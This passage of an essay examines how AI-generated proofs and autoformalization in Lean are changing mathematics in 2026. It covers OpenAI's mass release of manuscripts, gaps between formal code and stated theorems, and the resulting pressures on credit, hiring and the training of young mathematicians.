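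### Can models check the translation?

In the scenario in Litt's August essay, autoformalization becomes cheap and effective in 2028, and people use it to find and repair many gaps and errors in the literature. Speaking for himself, Litt doubted that people would remain necessary to check that statements and definitions mean what they should. He saw "no reason the models will not be able to do this effectively."

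Much of the first part happened within three months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly account of AI and mathematics, reports that a Meta paper in May claimed to formalize 26 textbooks but was full of errors. In September, Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November it could do so in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Correcting such errors is the kind of repair Litt described, and the fact that they were minor suggests that human refereeing had worked fairly well, at least for this theorem.

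Individual mathematicians are starting to use the technology too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean and gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

It is less clear whether models can replace human judgment of definitions. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. In the blogger's view, by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition of one of these groups would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. This supports Litt, since a machine supplied the evidence. But it works only for theorems that a small mistake would make false, and the example of the empty class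 of surfaces shows that a small mistake can also make a theorem trivially easy to prove.

A mathematician could accept Litt's claim about what models will be able to do and still want a person to read the definitions, because a model that misunderstands a concept may make the same mistake when writing the definition and when checking it. For now, a sensible compromise is for people to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and for Lean to check the proof. That is far less work than refereeing, though 5,600 lines is still a lot for a volunteer to read.

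In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven formalization experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) make a different case for human judgment. They want nearly all mathematics to have a formal version eventually, and they expect AI to help. But they argue that correctness is only part of the value, especially for theorems that nobody seriously doubted. They also value good definitions, which make later work easier, suggest generalizations and connect different subjects. In February, Math, Inc. produced AI-written code formalizing results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The team already working on the project found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean it up. The experts conclude that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

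That goes too far if the purpose is to find errors, since a clumsy formal proof still shows that a theorem is true. The claim is more convincing for a shared library, where later proofs will depend on the definitions added first. Models may well learn to write elegant definitions, as Litt would expect, but a check for correctness alone does not reward elegance.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

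Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it reflects one day of scrutiny rather than refereeing. At the pace of the third First Proof batch, refereeing every manuscript would take nearly a thousand days of expert time, and probably more, since the answers in that batch were short. OpenAI did act as referees expect an author to, correcting its errors quickly and, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, warning readers that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

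Readers also depended on OpenAI to sort the results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If it had released a confident manuscript for each, fewer than one in ten would have offered even partial progress, which is close to the bad case in the illustration. Outsiders can say little about how OpenAI chose which manuscripts to release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used.

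Around 45 percent of the manuscripts in the release came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. But the code did not always formally prove the main result. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases, it did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Estimates of the share of results with a full formal proof range from about a third (Quanta Magazine) to 42 percent (Leech and colleagues).

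The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it for the purposes of calculus. Lean verified a proof of one counterexample, enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) distinguishes that broader result from the one Lean checked. A reader who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think this meant the broader result.

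Litt had warned in August that a formalization may differ from its English text in ways readers don't notice. Readers might then trust the statements of past work, he wrote, but find it harder to trust the ideas. He thought translating formal proofs back into prose would help a bit, but expected it to be costly and slow. Avigad and colleagues report this problem in the October release, where many of the formal and informal versions diverge and most of the prose is "impenetrable." OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, is an even clearer case. The Lean proof leaves little doubt that the result is correct, but Avigad and colleagues think people mostly can't follow the informal proof.

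In tests, AI's exposition has also lagged behind its mathematics. In the third First Proof batch, nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood has criticized AI exposition too. Better exposition seems achievable, since Avigad and colleagues single out the unit distance work and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function as done well. Other mathematicians later built on both results.

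## How credit, careers and training could fail, and what Litt would change

Wood was one of about 40 people who met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in early August 2026 to discuss what mathematicians would do once AI became robustly superhuman. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes several futures they considered. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people using AI to work on one problem, or like physics, with AI models used the way physicists use particle accelerators, or like curating a museum, with people choosing among discoveries made by AI.

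Litt told the Post that he thought the bleak future he described in his talk was unlikely, but that mathematicians urgently needed to adapt. In that future, the technology works and nobody acts in bad faith. Proofs become easy to produce, but universities and journals keep rewarding people for them. Mathematicians therefore spend their time running models instead of learning mathematics, expertise declines, and eventually progress stalls.

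### From 2026 to 2029

The part of the story set in 2026 mostly describes things that had already happened. Litt showed that the weekly number of arXiv papers in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, was rising steeply, with smaller rises in other fields. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that monthly submissions in the most affected fields have almost doubled since 2025. He doesn't know how many of the extra papers are worthless and how many reflect faster research, but he argues that journals won't be able to handle continued growth in either case.

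Meanwhile, activity was falling on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer one another's questions. It had been declining for years as people moved to chat services such as Discord, but Litt thinks AI explains much of the drop since the start of 2025. He was struck that answers had fallen as well as questions. He found no sign that experts were spending more time on older unanswered questions, as they might have if people had only taken their easier questions to a chatbot. His explanation is plausible, but AI's effect is hard to separate from the longer decline.

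Litt also noticed that people kept finding the same results. Three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture, a bound on how often a sum of independent random quantities overshoots its average, at almost the same time. Two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. After Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by Anthropic's model Fable, an internal OpenAI model replicated it. Anthropic also replicated many of OpenAI's results. Two people who prove a theorem independently often use different ideas, so readers learn more from having both proofs than they do from similar proofs by similar models, which add much less. Litt values such work at roughly the cost of the computing, plus the news that existing models can solve the problem.

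In 2027, the best way to build a career is what Litt calls "playing the slot machine for conjectures." A coding agent can pick the conjectures, attempt them and check the results. Litt says some people already produce several short, correct papers a day this way. Often nobody reads the papers, not even the people who submit them, and nobody gains expertise by producing them.

Harlev's essay helps explain why people who dislike this might do it anyway. He compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Journals and hiring committees reward whoever solves a problem first and give little credit for good writing, so a mathematician who hurries gets ahead of careful colleagues and keeps up with hasty ones. Harlev felt this pressure after he used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory,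 the mathematics of waiting lines. He and his adviser spent three weeks improving the proof until its key ideas were clear, and partway through he began to worry that someone else would publish first.

The same pressure discourages people from talking about unfinished work, and several colleagues had told Litt they would no longer do so. Litt thinks models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and that some of their results complete the "last mile" of a problem after deep recent work by others. One of OpenAI's ten August results was an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. According to the Post, it bridged the gap between two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom.

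Long projects are most at risk. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody with a model will solve the problem you are working on, a two-month project has about a 90 percent chance of finishing first, but a two-year project has only about 29 percent. If giving talks about your ideas raises the monthly risk to 8 percent, the two-year project's chance drops to about 14 percent. Nobody knows the real risk, but any steady risk of this kind favors choosing short projects and keeping ideas private.

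Younger mathematicians describe the same fear. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after the doctorate) for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. One respondent's lab had presented unfinished work to a visiting student, who then sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another wrote that it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper.

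In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications to discuss how research should change. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that departments might accept research statements without future plans, presumably so that applicants don't have to give away their best ideas. That would protect applicants, but it would also make it routine for them to keep their plans secret.

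In Litt's story, autoformalization spreads in 2028, and by 2029 models build theories and make conjectures as well as resolving them. Humans do "lab science" with AI agents, perhaps directing computing power to questions they find interesting. The profession still rewards papers. Litt asks who is engaging with all this work and how anyone is training the next generation.

### How much of the story has evidence

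Mathematicians can already use AI to produce proofs with little effort, and the arXiv figures suggest that this has led to more papers. The rewards for mathematicians had barely changed by the autumn. Harvard CMSA says theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades, and urges departments to adopt other measures.

The evidence for declining expertise consists mainly of personal accounts. One survey respondent sometimes asks AI to digest an argument instead of struggling through it, and finds the struggle harder each time. Another had lost several weeks because a relevant AI-generated paper was unreadable and none of its human authors could clarify it, which is very close to what Litt described. But others in the survey said AI helped them understand papers faster because they no longer had to wait to meet their adviser to get an answer. In their September podcast,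 Li and Litt also distinguished between researchers who outsource their thinking and those who use AI to deepen it. These accounts don't show which effect is larger.

Expertise could also decline because people leave. In the survey, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics in the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, adds from the survey's charts that only 9 percent had become more likely to continue. He also reports that 77 percent felt less motivated to do research and 76 percent expected more difficulty getting a tenure-track job. These numbers are alarming but should be read with some caution. Brandenberger and colleagues distributed the survey through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and call it an informal temperature check. People worried about AI may have been more willing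 to answer. The survey also counts a student whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 80 percent the same as one who has decided to quit.

Some experts have engaged closely with AI's results. Kun and Thom quickly wrote a follow-up paper that simplified and extended OpenAI's work on non-sofic groups. Thom told the Post that the new concepts came from people working through the proof. So a machine-made result can give experts more to do, at least when it is important and close to what they already know.

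The claim that progress itself will stall is conjecture. The models in the story can do everything by 2029, so it isn't obvious why losing human experts would slow them down. If progress means human understanding, a stall follows almost directly from fewer people learning mathematics. If it means new and better theorems, Litt needs a further assumption, such as that models without expert guidance keep duplicating one another's work. He seems to recognize the difference, since he wrote in September that human understanding could stall, and "possibly even mathematical progress in the abstract."

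### Values before institutions

In his September essay, Litt says that too much writing on the subject, including some of his own, is about preserving the institutions of academic mathematics rather than its values. His examples are how to save journals and peer review, how to protect arXiv, and how mathematicians can remain gatekeepers. He considers it absurd to think anything like the current arrangement can survive. Hiring committees that count theorems give no direct credit for time spent with students who knock on a professor's door, or for the seminars and chance conversations he wants to keep. People who are afraid to discuss their work will also have fewer of those conversations.

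Litt also warns against waiting for things to return to normal. Some people hope that AI labs will lose interest in mathematics, that governments will nationalize them or break them up, or that a financial bubble will burst. Litt thinks the technology is the basic problem, whatever the labs do.

Sussman (2026), a postdoctoral mathematician at Northwestern University, traces the problem to rewards that predate AI. *Only Anatevka* discusses a petition that complained about AI labs racing to prove results. According to the petition, people already working on the same results may be "forced to abruptly abort" their projects. Sussman asks who would force them. An AI proof doesn't prevent anyone from finishing a different one, but the later proof earns little credit if the profession rewards only the first. Sussman concludes that mathematicians are blaming AI companies for a mismatch between their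 own values and incentives, which mathematicians have a responsibility to fix.

Bessis similarly writes that mathematicians complain in private about the obsession with who proved a theorem first, because much of the hard work lies in making sense of existing results. In public, their code of honor requires them to prove theorems and keep quiet about the rest, unless they have won a Fields Medal. AI makes this neglected work more urgent. Speaking to the Post, Bessis described a hypothetical mathematician who announces a big proof in a casual tweet while cooking pasta, and asked what incentive anyone would then have to "sort out the mess."

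Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, wants mathematicians to slow down and stop competing to publish. In *Slow Maths* (2026), she compares AI to doping in sport. She would value the idea behind a result, and the work of proofreading, rewriting and sharing methods, as highly as the technique that completes the proof. But sports authorities can test athletes for drugs, whereas a referee often can't tell whether a model helped with a proof, so an agreement to slow down would rely heavily on honesty. One survey respondent doubted that people were truthful about how much they used AI. A reader of Gallagher's essay objected that American funding agencies might lose interest in a slower subject, which would leave even less money for young people. Litt is more enthusiastic than Gallagher about using AI, and a change in what the profession rewards would address his worry without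 a ban.

### Judging the mathematician instead of the theorem

If theorems no longer show who is a good mathematician, universities need another way to decide whom to hire. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely on talks, interviews, sustained conversation and recommendation letters from people who know the applicant well. They would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as much as one proved without it, because they think committees should assess mathematicians rather than the origins of their theorems.

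Harvard CMSA recommends giving credit for many more activities, including posing new questions, formalizing mathematics, maintaining shared projects and turning AI proofs into readable mathematics. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about communication. The profession would also have to stop giving the most weight to the first proof of a result, especially when AI tools could have produced it with little work.

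Litt warns against rebuilding the profession around the models' current weaknesses, which include exposition and asking questions. His warning counts against part of this list. Once models write better expositions, a committee that rewards polished ones will face the same difficulty as one that rewards theorems, and an applicant could already ask a model to draft a video script. A live conversation still shows what the applicant understands, however good the models become, so by Litt's reasoning Etingof and Gerovitch's approach looks more durable.

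Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich expect universities to move in this direction. In their dialogue *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), they argue that a department has no reason to hire someone who neither contributes to human understanding nor communicates mathematics well. They estimate that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics for the first time takes three to five years of hard work, so a university that let its experts go couldn't replace them quickly. Koberda and Kontorovich call their conclusion the Hiring Value Theorem, but concede that only future hiring seasons will show whether it is right.

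Judging understanding directly takes a lot of time. If three professors each spent an hour talking to every one of 300 applicants, the interviews would take 900 hours, more than five months of full-time work for one person. A department would probably interview only a shortlist, and the quickest way to make one is to count papers. Who got the chance to show their understanding would then still depend on paper counts. Harvard CMSA admits that its recommendations may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty, but some of this extra work would recur every year.

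Interviews are also more subjective. Interviewers may favor confident speakers or students whose advisers they know, while a correct proof is hard to dismiss even when it comes from an unknown university. But counting theorems has become less fair too, because the count may partly reflect what applicants can spend on AI. One survey respondent feared a "class struggle" between applicants who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Among respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 percent paid at least partly with their own money.

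Harlev wants committees to announce new criteria in the current hiring season without waiting for the rest of the profession to agree. One department can do little alone, since its applicants also have to satisfy the other departments they apply to. But if no department moves first, the dilemma he describes will continue.

### Training students who could ask a model

Graduate training has a similar problem, because a student can now obtain a proof without learning how to find one. An anonymous doctoral student raised this problem with senior mathematicians in *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a group blog about AI and mathematics. The student argues that established researchers can direct AI well because they have intuition and taste, which probably came from years of failing at hard problems. Students who hand those problems to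 a model may never develop either. The student plans to leave academia because they don't want a career organizing and interpreting machine-made results, and says job security isn't the reason.

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied to the student in a 2026 post, also on Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that the danger is serious and has warned that mathematics is about to lose a generation. But he urges students to stay and change the profession from within, since nobody is in charge of its future. He also says that people with secure positions have a duty to protect those without them. That seems right, because a student whose next job depends on a committee can't easily defy its criteria.

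Etingof and Gerovitch would keep problem-solving as a training exercise even as it makes up less of mathematicians' professional output. They would add oral examinations to supervised written tests to get better evidence of what students have mastered. A doctoral thesis would no longer need to contain the first proof of anything. Its originality could lie in a method, a question or a connection between existing ideas. This would be a large change because, as *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, mathematicians treated the thesis as a reasonable sign that somebody was ready for independent research.

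Etingof and Gerovitch also propose a small, faculty-led lab in which students would use AI together. The group first discusses a problem without AI, and the students take notes. The faculty member then asks a model to respond to those notes. Different students check different parts of the response, and the group writes up the resulting ideas in a shared document, which it keeps revising with comments from students, faculty and AI. Because the students think about the problem before they see the model's answer, they still have to come up with their own ideas. Someone else in the room will also notice if a student hasn't understood the part they were checking.

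One survey respondent suggests giving students good small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's first paper began with tedious calculations that an older student needed. A model could probably do those calculations now, but they taught the respondent a lot and led to a friendship with a mentor who helped throughout the doctorate.

Such projects will help students only if committees give them credit for what they learn. Another respondent avoids AI during the doctorate because they fear it would weaken their ability to solve problems, and has seen students who use it publish more. Better training could therefore put students at a disadvantage unless hiring also changes.

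Reform may be too slow. A doctorate often takes about five years, so a student who starts in 2026 might finish in 2031, two years after models in Litt's story learn to do every research task. In November, *Hostages* (2026) still listed how to supervise a thesis, and what its defense would look like, among the questions facing the profession. In December, the organizers of a survey were asking theoretical computer scientists how FOCS, one of their two leading conferences, should change. Aaronson advertised the survey in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, above a guest post, Braverman (2026), that urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen instead of asking what will happen.

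If universities planned for robustly superhuman AI from the start, as Litt advises, they would not have to redesign their criteria after every new model. But students applying for jobs this winter need to know what hiring committees will reward, and several survey respondents said nobody had told them.
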